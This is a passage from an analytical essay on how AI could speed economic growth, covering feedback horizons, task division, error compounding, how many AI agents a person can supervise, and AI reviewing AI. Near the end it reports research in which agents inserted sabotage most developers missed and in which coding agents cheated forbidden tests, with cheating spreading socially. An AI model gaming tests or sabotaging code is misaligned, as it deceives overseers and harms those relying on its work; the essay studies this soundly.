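Pay is not a reliable guide to the share of work either. The amount a firm will pay someone depends on how much it would lose by hiring the next-best candidate, so pay reflects how scarce a skill is as well as what the work contributes. If thousands of people could run the pump company equally well, the job might pay little even though the company could not do without it. Pay also rises with the size of the firm, because a chief executive who increases profits by 1% is worth $100,000 a year to a firm that earns $10 million and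 $10 million to one that earns $1 billion. If AI made most other work plentiful, the pay for good strategic judgment could rise a great deal without anyone getting better at it.

### Barak and Edelman's argument from unpredictability

The computer scientists Barak and Edelman argued in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* (2022) that strategy is a poor use of superior intelligence. They were writing about whether AI could seize power from people, but their reasoning also applies to competition between firms.

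Barak and Edelman distinguish work that people can judge on its own merits, such as a program or a bridge design, from strategies that nobody can judge with confidence until someone has carried them out. This is close to the difference between short and long feedback horizons. A bridge must stand for decades, but they count designing it as short-term work because engineers can test the design before anyone builds it.

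Barak and Edelman's main claim is that intelligence helps less as decisions reach further into the future. They use weather forecasting as their model, where powerful computers greatly improve forecasts for the next few days, but the advantage shrinks for later dates. Eventually the best model does no better than a simple rule, such as giving the average for the time of year. They think economies and politics behave in much the same way, partly because both involve so many people who are hard to predict.

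Barak and Edelman then imagine two firms. One has a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, while AI runs the other entirely. Both can use the same short-term AI, so the second firm's only possible advantage is in long-range strategy, where extra intelligence helps least. The human chief executive could still ask AI what would happen if the firm sold a product at a loss to gain market share, and could follow the reasoning. They doubt the value of plans that a board would have to accept on trust because the only justification, as with a chess computer's queen sacrifice, is an enormous tree of moves and countermoves.

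As evidence, they cite Swedish data from Dal Bó and colleagues on men's scores in the army's entrance tests and their later earnings.

| Occupation | Average cognitive score (standard deviations above the mean) | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 0.4 | 675 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 0.6 | 1,046 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 0.85 | 1,926 |
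| Mayors | 0.6 | 679 |
| Members of parliament | 0.7 | 802 |
| Lawyers and judges | 0.9 | 568 |
| Economists | 1.0 | 530 |
| Doctors | 1.2 | 640 |

Chief executives of large firms earned three times as much as doctors but had lower scores. Barak and Edelman argue that if processing information quickly were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scores, about three standard deviations above the mean.

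### Replies to Barak and Edelman

The Swedish figures are weaker evidence than they look. Chief executives of larger firms have higher scores than those of smaller firms, so ability may well help. When firms also select for charm, stamina and knowledge of an industry, the average score of their hires will fall, even if intelligence is just as valuable as before. Barak and Edelman reply that companies paying such high salaries would already have hired cleverer people if that made them better off. But the weaving firms near Mumbai had not been using practices that raised productivity by 17%, so firms do sometimes overlook large gains. The averages in the table also differ by less than one standard deviation, so they are a poor basis for predicting what an AI far more capable than any person could do.

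A deeper objection is that some things remain predictable over long periods. Weather keeps returning to the same range of conditions, so today's weather soon stops being useful for forecasting, but wealth and technology accumulate. A company that builds factories, trains engineers and improves its methods can expect to be stronger in ten years, even if it has no idea which products will sell. One reply is that simple rules already capture most of what is predictable, so a brilliant planner would gain little over an ordinary one. That seems right for a rule such as "save and invest", which any competent board can follow. It is less convincing for technology, where a firm or government must choose among many lines of research and a good choice can make later discoveries easier for decades.

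The growth effects that Jones and Olken found are only partial evidence that long-range planning is useful. They suggest that leaders' choices can have lasting consequences, which must be true for long-range planning to be useful. But a lucky choice can also have lasting consequences that nobody foresaw.

Even if Barak and Edelman are right, strategy could still hold back growth. They compare people who use short-horizon AI with AI that can also plan for the long term, and unpredictability would limit both. If nobody can tell in advance which pump will succeed, even a perfect strategist would have to wait for the clinical trial, as managers do now. Their argument implies that an economy would lose little by limiting AI to short-horizon work, but not that such an economy would grow ten times faster. Long-horizon AI might also have advantages besides better judgment, such as reaching each decision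 sooner or making decisions for thousands of firms that could not find a competent manager.

Another objection, from a reader of Barak and Edelman, is that scientists and engineers also need long-term plans, while many executives aim at the next quarter's results and many politicians at the next election. The mathematician Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem about three-dimensional shapes, well before anyone knew it would work, and Grigori Perelman later turned it into a proof. Software engineers likewise choose a program's basic structure long before they know what others will need to add. Many jobs therefore include long-horizon decisions, often alongside work that someone could check the same day, and a chief executive's week may include plenty of short tasks too.

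## Dividing long jobs into short tasks

Many jobs mix slow decisions with quick tasks, so a firm can often give AI more to do by dividing the work differently. Suppose the pump company wants an alarm that warns patients when insulin stops flowing, and one engineer would need six months to build it. A manager splits the job into parts, such as reading the pressure sensor, deciding when to sound the alarm and recording each event. Someone writes down what each part must do and how to test it. AI then programs the parts separately, tests check each one within minutes, and an engineer joins them and tries the finished alarm on a bench.

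Every piece of the programming now has a short feedback horizon. But a bench test shows only that the alarm sounds when something blocks the tube. It takes months of use to learn whether patients wake up for it or switch it off because it sounds too often. Whoever wrote the specification chose the alarm's sensitivity, and dividing up the programming doesn't reveal any sooner whether that choice was right.

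### Pins and logarithms

Adam Smith began *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) with a pin factory where ten men shared about 18 operations. Together they made some 48,000 pins a day, or 4,800 each. Smith doubted that an untrained man working alone could make 20. In 1832 the mathematician Charles Babbage added that dividing work also lowers wage costs. A pin-maker who did everything would need enough skill for the hardest operation, and would earn a skilled wage even while doing the easiest. By dividing the work, an employer can buy just the amount of each skill that the product needs. By the same logic, a firm should keep its people for the work that AI can't do.

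Babbage thought that mental work could be divided too. In the 1790s, the French engineer Gaspard de Prony organised the calculation of an enormous set of mathematical tables. A few leading mathematicians chose the formulas. Seven or eight others turned the formulas into numbers and instructions, and 60 to 80 people then filled in the tables using only addition and subtraction. The middle group could check the results without repeating the calculations.

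De Prony's project was close to what a firm with short-horizon AI would want. A few people made the difficult choices, and a large, cheap workforce did steps that someone could check immediately. It worked because mathematicians already had a method for reducing a logarithm to additions that would give the right answer if each addition was correct. Nobody has a comparable method for choosing which pump to develop.

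### Where specialisation stops

Smith thought that the size of the market limited how far people could divide their work. The economists Becker and Murphy (1994), in *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge*, argue that the cost of coordinating specialists usually stops it sooner. In their model, a product requires many tasks, all of them necessary, and n identical workers each take an equal share. A worker with fewer tasks gets better at them, so output per worker, B, rises with n. The cost of coordination per worker, C, rises too, because larger teams have more misunderstandings, more breakdowns and more people who shirk. Each worker's net output is

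y = B(n) − C(n)

and the best team size is the one at which adding another specialist would raise B and C by the same amount.

For example, let B = 10√n and C = n. Someone working alone produces 9, and a team of 25 produces 25 per worker. In a team of 100, coordination uses up all the gains from specialisation, and net output is zero. If C fell by half, the best team would have 100 members and each would produce 50. Halving C doubles output per worker because it also makes a finer division of labour worthwhile.

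Becker and Murphy give examples of work that is hard to divide because its parts depend on one another. Few paediatricians specialise in a single childhood disease, since parents often don't know what is wrong with their child and would have to visit several doctors. If each historian studied only a few years, they would constantly have to consult one another about what came before and after.

AI changes both the benefits of dividing work and the difficulty of coordinating it. A single AI model can already do many kinds of task, so it gains little from practising just one. Dividing work still helps because AI does short tasks more reliably and people can check them sooner. AI can also read a long hand-over note in seconds, which should make coordination easier. Becker and Murphy's economic model then predicts a finer division of labour. *The Demand for Coordination* uses a different model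 and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, that easier communication often leads to less specialisation. When people can easily keep one another informed, a firm can give each of them a broad job and let them adapt it as they go. On that view, a firm with good AI might give a whole project to one agent.

### Building long work from short AI tasks

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler proposed that advanced AI could consist of many separate services, with no single agent pursuing long-term goals. Each service does a bounded task, such as translating a document or testing a design, and then stops. Some services divide large jobs and combine the results, and others develop new services. Drexler called this *comprehensive AI services* and argued that it could provide general intelligence without any one system needing to act over long periods.

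The arrangement still needs something that can divide a job well and tell whether the division has worked. For a company's strategy, no service could quickly tell whether the division had worked, no matter how many other services had contributed to the plan.

Cotra suggested building long decisions out of short steps of reasoning. A founder who decides to sell a company can usually explain why in a few sentences. The founder might say that the offer is more than the company is worth, because the company would need many more users to justify the price and the founder has no good ideas for finding them. A model could learn to take steps of this size and combine large numbers of them into a decision. Developers could then train it to reach the same decision without the intermediate steps. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess and Go in a similar way, by searching many possible moves and then learning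 to imitate the result of the search.

AlphaZero's training also used the result of every game, whereas the founder will probably never learn what the company would have been worth if nobody had sold it. A reviewer can check that each sentence in the argument for selling follows from the one before, but the argument also assumes that there is no good way to find more users. If that assumption is wrong, the argument leads to a bad sale even though every step follows.

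### Experiments with people who saw only one part

*Factored cognition* means solving a hard problem by dividing it into parts that people or machines can do without knowing about the rest. The research organisation Ought (2020) tested whether a group could judge an argument when no member had seen all of it. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then supported the claim with smaller claims and quotations from the review, and a second expert added quotations against it. Each judge saw only one step, such as a smaller claim and its quotations. Several judges rated each step, and the group accepted the main claim only if every step passed.

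The method gave the right answer for 34 of 49 claims, or 69%, while people who saw only the claim did no better than chance. It rejected 24 of the 25 false claims, but also 14 of the 24 true ones. Ought chose the pass mark after seeing the results, and other pass marks lowered accuracy to as little as 55%. Rejecting every claim would have scored 51%. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that people can judge arguments divided into parts, and even the longest of these arguments had only about four steps.

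The mistakes are more informative than the average. One false claim said that a film was about high-school activists. A judge could reasonably accept it because the quotations called the activists "rich kids" and "brats". The rest of the review showed that they were young adults, but the evidence was too scattered for any short quotation to correct the mistake. In another argument, the smaller claims showed that the reviewer was glad a banned film had reached the world and that the film made political statements. Judges accepted the conclusion that the reviewer was glad the political statements had spread, but the reviewer had welcomed the film's artistic treatment of history. Ought examined nine false claims that the judges had accepted under one pass mark, and in eight the judges had failed to notice that important evidence was missing.

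Making something new in separate pieces is harder still. *Solving math problems by relay* describes a 2018 experiment in which each player worked on a programming problem for ten minutes, then passed the code and notes to someone new to the problem. The players solved some of the problems, but less efficiently than one person working alone. One player sometimes received a ten-page document and spent the whole turn reading it. If catching up takes eight of the ten minutes, the relay uses five minutes of labour for every minute of new work. The same player made the most progress when an earlier player had left a self-contained next step, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

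The organisers drew no firm conclusion about factored cognition, because the problems, the teams or the software could have caused the difficulties. The results probably also understate how well dividing work would go for AI, which can read ten pages in less than ten minutes, although faster reading would not recover anything earlier workers did not write down.

Researchers who study crowdsourcing, in which strangers do paid work online, have had more success by giving workers more of the context. In *Expert Crowdsourcing with Flash Teams*, software divided projects such as film animation and course design among experts and managed the hand-overs between them. These teams needed half the working time of self-managed teams. But someone could still lay out each project as a sequence of tasks.

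Valentine, Retelny and colleagues argue in *Flash Organizations* that very small tasks suit only goals simple enough to plan fully in advance. For open-ended work, they gave online workers roles, teams and a hierarchy, and let them change the plan as they learned more. These teams completed projects in product design, software and game production. This shows that strangers can do complex work together at short notice, but these workers did so by seeing more than their own part of the project. An AI version would likewise need agents that could notice when the plan was wrong.

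### How errors accumulate

A long chain of short tasks can fail even when each task is easy. If AI does each of 100 tasks correctly 99% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it gets all of them right with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. If checks catch and fix nine in ten mistakes, the error rate per task falls to 0.1% and the chance of success rises to 90%.

| Number of steps | No checks | Checks repair 9 errors in 10 | Checks repair 99 errors in 100 |
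|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% | 90% |

Each tenfold improvement in checking lets a firm do a project about ten times as long with the same chance of success. A second, independent reviewer who also catches nine mistakes in ten would move a firm from the middle column to the right-hand one. But two copies of the same AI are unlikely to be that independent. Even different models tend to fail at the same things on METR's tasks, so a second AI reviewer may miss much of what the first missed.

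Reviewers also reject some good work. If a reviewer approves 90% of sound steps, an argument with four sound steps passes 66% of the time. This may help explain why Ought's judges turned down so many true claims. A firm can ask the AI to redo a rejected step, so false alarms mostly waste time and money.

More seriously, a reviewer who sees only one step can check it only against the instructions for that step. If the pump company's specification sets the alarm to sound after ten minutes, but patients need it to sound after two, every part can pass its tests and the alarm will still be unsafe. Suppose the specification is wrong in one project in five. Then even perfect checks on all 100 steps would give a success rate of 80%, and checks that fix nine in ten errors would give 72%.

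Parts that work separately can also fail when combined. NASA lost its Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because one team's software reported thruster force in imperial units and another team's software treated the figures as metric. Testing the two programs together could have revealed the mismatch quickly, so short-horizon AI could find and fix many such errors if someone thought to run the tests. But the number of possible mismatches grows quickly as parts are added. A project with 100 parts has 4,950 pairs, and designers keep the job manageable by making most parts independent of most others.

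Hand-overs also lose information. An engineer who has taken calls from patients may know that many of them sleep with the pump under a pillow, where a quiet alarm is useless. If the engineer never wrote this down, neither the AI that programs the alarm nor the AI that checks its work can take it into account. A firm can reduce the loss by recording more and giving every agent access to the records, though someone still has to recognise which details matter. The legal scholar Yochai Benkler argued in 2002 that projects such as open-source software are limited by how well the work separates into small modules and how easily the modules can be combined, not by the total size of the work (quoted in Bernstein 2017).

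### Why a run of tasks is worth more than scattered ones

Every hand-over between AI and a person costs something, so the order of the steps affects how much a firm gains. In the model of Demirer and colleagues, a person must check the result whenever AI finishes a step and the work returns to human hands. If AI does several steps in a row, the person checks only the last result. When the check finds a fault, the AI tries the whole run again. The expected human time is therefore

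time to check the last step / (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ)

where each q is the chance that AI gets that step right. A longer run fails more often but needs only one check per attempt.

Their clearest example has four steps, two that are easy for AI and two that are hard. Each easy step takes a person 8 minutes to do or 6 minutes to check, and AI gets it right 70% of the time. Each hard step takes a person 6 minutes to do or 3.5 minutes to check, and AI gets it right 30% of the time. A person doing all four steps needs 28 minutes. The table gives the lowest possible human time in two arrangements, and its second row extends the example to a better AI.

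| AI's success rate on the easy steps | Easy and hard steps alternate | Easy steps next to each other |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 28 minutes | 24.2 minutes |
| 90% | 25.3 minutes | 19.4 minutes |

At a 70% success rate, AI is no use when easy and hard steps alternate, because checking and retrying one easy step takes 8.6 minutes and doing it by hand takes 8. When the easy steps are adjacent, one check covers both. At a 90% success rate, the firm saves about three times as much if the easy steps are adjacent. A company that finds AI disappointing on isolated tasks may therefore gain a good deal by reordering the same work.

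A run can even be worth extending through a step that AI does badly. In another of their examples, AI succeeds at three consecutive steps 95%, 30% and 90% of the time. Assigning each step to AI or a human, whichever takes less human time, uses 35.4 units of that time in total. Giving all three steps to AI uses 15.6, even though the whole run succeeds only about once in four attempts.

This result depends on a quick and perfect final check. If the check missed one faulty result in ten, about 22% of the results the firm accepted would be faulty, because most of the AI's attempts are bad. Retrying also doesn't help with a step that the AI always gets wrong. Where the only reliable check is several years of use, each failed attempt takes years to detect. Chaining is therefore a strong reason to expect large gains in work that someone can judge at the end of the run, such as software with thorough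 tests, but a weak reason to expect them where feedback takes much longer.

Some evidence suggests that AI use already follows this pattern. Demirer and colleagues combined lists of the tasks in each occupation with records of what people used Claude for, and had a language model put the tasks in order. AI did tasks in runs that averaged 1.45 tasks, which is very short but longer than chance would produce. After allowing for differences between occupations, people were about five percentage points more likely to use AI for a task if they also used it for a neighbouring one. In a separate set of 525 business processes, where practitioners had recorded the order of the steps, firms used AI less when the steps suited to it were scattered. Scattering had no clear effect in the occupation data, and none of these results shows that the order of tasks caused the differences in AI use.

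### When the quality of every task multiplies

In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer proposed a theory of production in which one badly done task can ruin everything else. He named it after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure caused the space shuttle *Challenger* to break apart in 1986. In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) apply the theory to AI by multiplying together the quality of every task in a job. They find that automating one task changes the value of automating the others, so firms may need to adopt several kinds of automation at once.

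*How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* explains the model step by step. A worker divides a fixed number of hours equally among n tasks, and the quality of each task is proportional to the time spent on it. When AI takes over k of them, the worker spreads the same hours over the rest. If the AI's quality is r times what the worker used to achieve, output changes by a factor of

rᵏ × (n/(n − k))ⁿ⁻ᵏ

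If a job has four tasks and an AI does one of them as well as the worker did, output rises by a factor of about 2.4, because the worker can spend a third more time on each of the other three. If the AI does two tasks that well, the factor is 4. Output would rise even if the AI did a single task only half as well as the worker. Gans and Goldfarb call this the *focus* effect. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans gives the example of a manager who spends less time on scheduling and more on a difficult negotiation.

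The assumption that quality rises in proportion to time is much too generous for long-horizon work. If the head of the pump company has four days to choose the next pump instead of one, the choice will probably be better, but not four times as good, because much of what determines the pump's success can't be known in advance. The model also places no upper limit on quality, but in Kremer's theory quality is the share of a product's value that survives a worker's mistakes, so it can't exceed 100%. Once AI does its tasks almost perfectly, improving it further adds almost nothing, and the weak-link limit applies again.

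A firm also has less reason to automate one task in a job when its workers still have others to do. Suppose automating a task costs $10 million. If the workers have 19 other tasks, the firm pays for the automation and keeps paying their wages, whereas automating their last remaining task would save their entire wages. One slow decision that AI can't make could therefore discourage a firm from automating the rest of a job, even if AI can already do it.

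Firms can get round this by changing which tasks each job includes, though that takes time. Gans describes a hospital where AI has begun to read scans. The hospital could create one broad job that combines advising doctors with overseeing the AI, or give the two tasks to different specialists. Similarly, if each of the pump company's 500 employees spent a tenth of the week on slow decisions, the company could in principle combine those decisions into 50 full-time jobs and give AI the rest of the work.

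Whether this would work depends on why the decisions were spread out. Demirer and colleagues point out that a professor wipes the board between topics, although a lower-paid worker could do it, because finding and briefing someone mid-lecture would cost more than it saved. The same reason may explain why the person who answers patients' complaints also decides which faults to report to the engineers. If a specialist made that decision, someone would have to explain every complaint to them, and they would lack the practice in listening to patients that made the judgment good.

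## How many AI agents one person can supervise

However a firm divides its work, someone has to brief the AI, answer its questions and check the results. A firm can run as many copies as it likes of an AI *agent*, a model that carries out tasks using tools such as web browsers and code editors. It can't copy the person in charge, so that person's attention becomes the scarce input. The work someone can delegate per hour of attention is

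task length / attention needed per task

where task length is still the time a skilled human would take. If an eight-hour task needs 20 minutes of attention, the ratio is 24 to 1. If a ten-minute task needs two minutes, it is 5 to 1.

The attention a finished task requires includes the time a person spends on failed attempts. If the AI succeeds half the time and every attempt takes 20 minutes to brief and check, each finished task takes 40 minutes of attention on average, and the ratio falls from 24 to 12.

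Adding agents does not change the ratio. Someone who spends 20 minutes on each task can handle three tasks an hour, whether the firm has three agents or 3,000. Faster agents don't help either once the supervisor is fully occupied. The ratio rises if tasks get longer without needing more attention, or if checking gets quicker. If automatic tests cut the 20 minutes to ten, the ratio doubles to 48 to 1.

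At 24 to 1, people still do about 4% of the work even if they delegate everything else. By Amdahl's law, output could then rise at most 24-fold. If the whole economy reached that limit in ten years, growth would average 37% a year, well above Cotra's standard. At 5 to 1, growth would average 17%, below the standard. But both ratios assume that someone can check the work in minutes, so they don't apply to strategy work.

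### Fan-out and queues

Robot researchers studied a similar problem long before AI agents existed. They call the number of robots that one person can keep working at once the *fan-out*. In 2004 Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, proposed the formula

fan-out = activity time / interaction time

Activity time is how long a robot works usefully after each command, and interaction time is how long the person needs to deal with the robot.

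Olsen and Wood tested the formula with simulated robots that searched mazes. Groups of eight people raced for cash prizes, each with 18 robots and ten targets to find. The simplest robots stopped at the first obstacle, while the cleverest planned routes around nearby obstacles. On average, people kept 1.5 of the simplest robots moving and 5.1 of the cleverest. In mazes with fewer obstacles, the figures were 1.8 and 9.1. The attention each command needed, calculated from the formula, was about the same for both types, so the cleverest robots mainly needed help less often. When a smaller screen forced people to scroll around the maze, the number of the cleverest robots they kept moving fell from 5.1 to 4.0.

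Faster robots lowered fan-out. When Olsen and Wood tripled the speed of the simple robots, the average number moving fell from 2.5 to 0.9, so total movement (the number of moving robots multiplied by their speed) rose by only 5%. Speed helped more with a third type of robot, which bounced off obstacles. Making these robots five times faster raised total movement by about 80%, partly because people had fewer of them to keep track of at any moment.

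The same arithmetic applies to an AI agent doing an eight-hour task that needs 20 minutes of attention.

| Time the AI takes | Agents one person can keep busy | Hours of human work delegated per hour of attention |
|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 12 | 24 |
| 1 hour | 3 | 24 |
| 20 minutes | 1 | 24 |
| 10 minutes | half the time of one | 24 |

The number of agents someone runs is therefore a poor measure of how much work they delegate. A developer with three fast agents may get as much done as one with 12 slow ones.

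Interaction time also rises with the number of agents, because the supervisor has to notice which one needs help and remember what it was doing. How long people leave a robot alone also depends on how much they trust it. Olsen and Wood at first overestimated this time, because users often stepped in early or set nearby goals that they were sure the robot could reach.

Agents also don't take turns asking for help. *SARC* (2026), a framework for controlling AI agents, applies a standard queueing formula to their requests:

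average wait = P / (cμ − λ)

Here c is the number of supervisors, μ is how many requests each can answer per hour, λ is how many arrive per hour, and P is the chance that a new request has to wait. If a request takes five minutes on average to answer, μ is 12, which gives the following waits.

| Requests per hour | Share of the supervisor's time in use | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 50% | 5 minutes |
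| 9 | 75% | 15 minutes |
| 11 | 92% | 55 minutes |

At 12 requests an hour, the formula gives an endless queue. In practice, agents waiting for an answer stop asking new questions, so the queue levels off with many agents idle. Idle agents cost little, so a firm might accept long waits to keep its supervisors fully occupied, but its projects would take longer. Waiting can also be dangerous. If an agent asks to change a live payment system and nobody can answer before the change becomes hard to undo, *SARC* requires the system to refuse the change.

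Supervisors can shorten waits by sharing a queue. If two supervisors together receive 18 requests an hour, the average wait is about six minutes, compared with 15 if each handles nine alone. But both would have to understand what all the agents are doing. Whetten, Goodrich and Guo found evidence, from an experiment and a simulation of teams directing robots, that operators may be more effective when they work below maximum capacity.

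### Passing hard problems upwards

Many firms already save experts' time by having other people handle common problems. The economist Luis Garicano modelled this in 2000 as a *knowledge hierarchy*, in which workers solve the problems they can and pass the rest to someone who knows more. *Knowledge-based Hierarchies*, a survey by Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg (2014), explains that experts can reuse their knowledge but have limited time. It also cites evidence from American law firms that more knowledgeable managers lead larger teams.

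The number of workers one expert can support, known as the *span of control*, depends on how often they need help and how long helping takes. Ide and Talamàs (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, write this as

h × n × (1 − z) = 1

where n is the span of control, z is the share of problems that workers solve alone, and h is the time the expert spends on each request as a fraction of the time a worker spends on a problem. For example, if a support call takes ten minutes, the person answering it needs help with one call in 20, and helping takes five minutes, then h is 0.5, z is 0.95 and n is 40.

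Ide and Talamàs add AI to this model and assume that computing power is plentiful, so human time is the scarce resource. The effect on people's work depends on the AI's level of knowledge. "Basic" AI matches today's workers and takes over routine work, which moves some people into solving harder problems. "Advanced" AI matches today's experts and can answer workers' questions, which pushes some of the less knowledgeable experts back into routine work.

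They also consider AI that can only advise, which helps the least knowledgeable people most because it answers their questions without competing for their jobs. But total output is lower than when AI can also do the work itself. In the pump company's call centre, an AI adviser would still need a person on every call. If the AI took the calls and passed on one in 20, one person could cover 40 lines.

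A supervisor can become less valuable even as their span of control grows. Suppose h is 0.1, AI agents solve 80% of problems alone, and a human expert can solve 95%. The expert can support 50 agents, which would solve 40 out of 50 problems alone and 47.5 with help, a gain of 7.5. If the agents improve to 90%, the expert can support 100 of them, but the gain falls to 5 because fewer problems remain that only the expert can solve. In Ide and Talamàs's model, this gain sets the expert's pay.

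That calculation assumes that the firm can use the agents' work without supervision. If a person has to approve everything before the firm can use it, the whole 95 depends on the expert, and human attention limits total output. Software with good tests may be closer to the first case, while medical devices are closer to the second because a mistake can injure a patient.

The model also assumes that workers know when they have failed to solve a problem. An AI that confidently gives a wrong answer won't pass the problem up to its supervisor. This assumption is a serious weakness for work with a long feedback horizon, where the AI may have no sign that anything has gone wrong.

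Short-horizon AI may beat experts at quick tasks and do worse than an ordinary manager at slow ones, so it also doesn't fit the labels "basic" or "advanced". *The Turing Valley* (2024) extends the theory to cases where people and AI know different things, rather than one simply knowing more. Together they can solve problems that neither could solve alone, so a hierarchy that mixes them is more useful than the simpler model implies.

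There may be too few people able to check the agents' work. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes firms in which one expert checker steers a large number of agents. It also warns that AI could take the entry-level jobs in which people now become experts. If it did, output would rise at first, but firms would later run short of checkers.

### People directing coding agents

Programmers have the most experience of supervising AI agents, and most of them seem to run only a few. For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 developers and researchers at Microsoft who regularly ran several agents at once. Most usually ran two to four, including eight who ran three. Each person's maximum was between three and eight, not counting the small, separate jobs that one of them had handed to 20 agents in the cloud. Another, who ran five or six at a time, was almost always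 redirecting the agents or answering their questions.

Long and colleagues then built a tool that helped developers plan the work and see which agents needed attention. In a trial with 16 developers, it raised the average peak number of agents from 2.3 to 3.3 and the number of small jobs completed per minute by 63%. The developers found it easier to keep track of the agents, but they did not feel significantly more in control or more successful when they stepped in. The tasks took about 15 minutes in total, so the trial is weak evidence about supervising a project that lasts for weeks.

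The number of agents one person can supervise can change quickly. In March 2026, the engineer Rémy Duthu thought two was the most one person could manage. Eleven weeks later, in *How Agents Work With Parallel Agents* (2026), Duthu reported sometimes running a dozen with less strain, and said reviewing code had become the bottleneck.

The supervision each task needs also seems to be falling. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Anthropic staff stepped in 5.4 times per session with the company's coding agent, Claude Code, in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Among all users, half of the agent's turns (the periods it worked before stopping) lasted less than about 45 seconds, but the longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes.

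Experienced users let the agent act without approving each step in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for newer users. But they also interrupted it more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5%. They seem to have replaced routine approval with watching the agent and stepping in when needed. Claude also stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. This suggests it can recognise some of the problems it should refer to a person, though Anthropic cautions that it may not stop at the right moments.

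In about 400,000 sessions covered by Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the plan. Each instruction led to around ten actions by the agent. With the same AI, users who knew the subject well got about 12 actions per instruction and novices got five, so how much work a person gets from an agent for a given amount of attention also depends on that person's expertise.

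There are few direct measurements of review time, but people can't be reading everything agents write. Claude wrote an average of 2,400 words per turn, which would take an adult about ten minutes to read. Long and colleagues cite estimates that an agent writes 140 to 200 lines of code a minute, while a person reading carefully can get through 20 to 40. They also cite a study of more than 100 developers in which 94% failed to notice sabotage that an agent had inserted. Skimming increases the amount of work a person appears to supervise with the same attention, but some of that increase comes from missing mistakes.

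Developers also limit how many agents they can supervise by giving them small jobs. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), participants delegated mostly small tasks, rarely watched the agents work and relied on checking the results afterwards. This keeps each check manageable, but the agent does less work for the attention each task takes. In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) observed 19 developers and studied online discussions among other developers. Developers saved attention by planning more carefully at the start, having other agents do some of the supervising, and turning advice they kept repeating into written instructions that agents could reuse.

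Faster coding does not help a company much if the finished code waits for review. LeadDev, a publication for software managers, describes a study by the company Faros AI in which AI assistants raised developers' output but not their companies' productivity. The gains faded when reviews piled up, tests broke or the release process couldn't keep pace.

### What large agent projects achieved

*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes how an OpenAI team reorganised its work to avoid this bottleneck. The team spent five months building a product for internal use without writing any code by hand. Three engineers, later seven, directed OpenAI's Codex agents, which produced about a million lines of code and some 1,500 completed changes. Lopopolo estimates that writing the code by hand would have taken ten times as long.

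That implies a ratio of about 10 to 1. Each engineer averaged 3.5 changes a day, or about 2.3 hours of human time per change in an eight-hour day. Much of that time went into building tools and writing guidance for the agents, so the ratio might improve as the team reuses them.

Human testing soon slowed the project, so the team let agents operate the product, read its error logs and record videos of faults before and after fixing them. It also moved almost all code review to other agents. For a time the engineers spent every Friday, a fifth of their week, cleaning up poor code, until they wrote down their standards and had agents enforce them. Some agents worked on one task for more than six hours, often while the engineers slept. Lopopolo says nobody yet knows whether a program built this way will stay coherent over several years, which is the part of the result that will take longest to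 check. Few organisations have gone so far. At Google DeepMind, people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes in October 2026.

Other projects used many more agents per person. The coding company Cursor used hundreds of agents to build a web browser, a job that Fortune (2026) says could take a human team months. Some agents planned, others wrote code, and a "judge" decided at the end of each cycle whether the project was finished. Together they produced over a million lines of code. Ars Technica's *Sixteen Claude AI agents working together created a new C compiler* (2026) describes how an Anthropic researcher had 16 agents write a compiler, a program that turns source code into instructions a computer can run. The agents wrote 100,000 lines in two weeks with little supervision, for about $20,000.

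These projects show that a few people can direct a great deal of programming. But browsers and compilers are unusually easy to check, because people already agree on what they should do. Willison, in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, calls browsers' existing test suites a "cheat code".

### Whether AI can supervise AI

If agents can check one another's work, people need to review only the cases the agents escalate. Suppose an AI reviewer handles nine out of ten results and each of the others still takes 20 minutes of a person's time. The average human time per eight-hour task falls to two minutes, and the number of agents one person can supervise rises from 24 to 240. How well this works depends on which errors the AI reviewer misses.

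In Ide and Talamàs's model, no firm uses AI as both worker and supervisor, because an AI supervisor would know only what the AI workers know. In practice, AI reviewers can still help, since checking work is often easier than doing it and a reviewer can run tests that the worker skipped. But agents may miss the same errors, and they can learn bad habits from each other.

Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents to test how cheating spreads (*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*). The agents received programming problems with one faulty test, which correct code would always fail. They could submit correct code anyway, report the fault, or cheat by writing code to pass the faulty test, which their instructions forbade.

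Only 7% of agents cheated when working alone. Vaid then gave teams of agents a shared record of their teammates' submissions and whether the system had accepted them. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. On problems like these, a supervisor who expected two of 50 agents to cheat could find that 47 had.

An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that saw the rejected cheats went on to cheat themselves. Although the reviewer kept bad code out, which matters most to the firm, it would have to keep rejecting the same trick. When the record showed that an audit had later reversed a cheat's acceptance, 68% of agents still copied the cheat, down from 96%.

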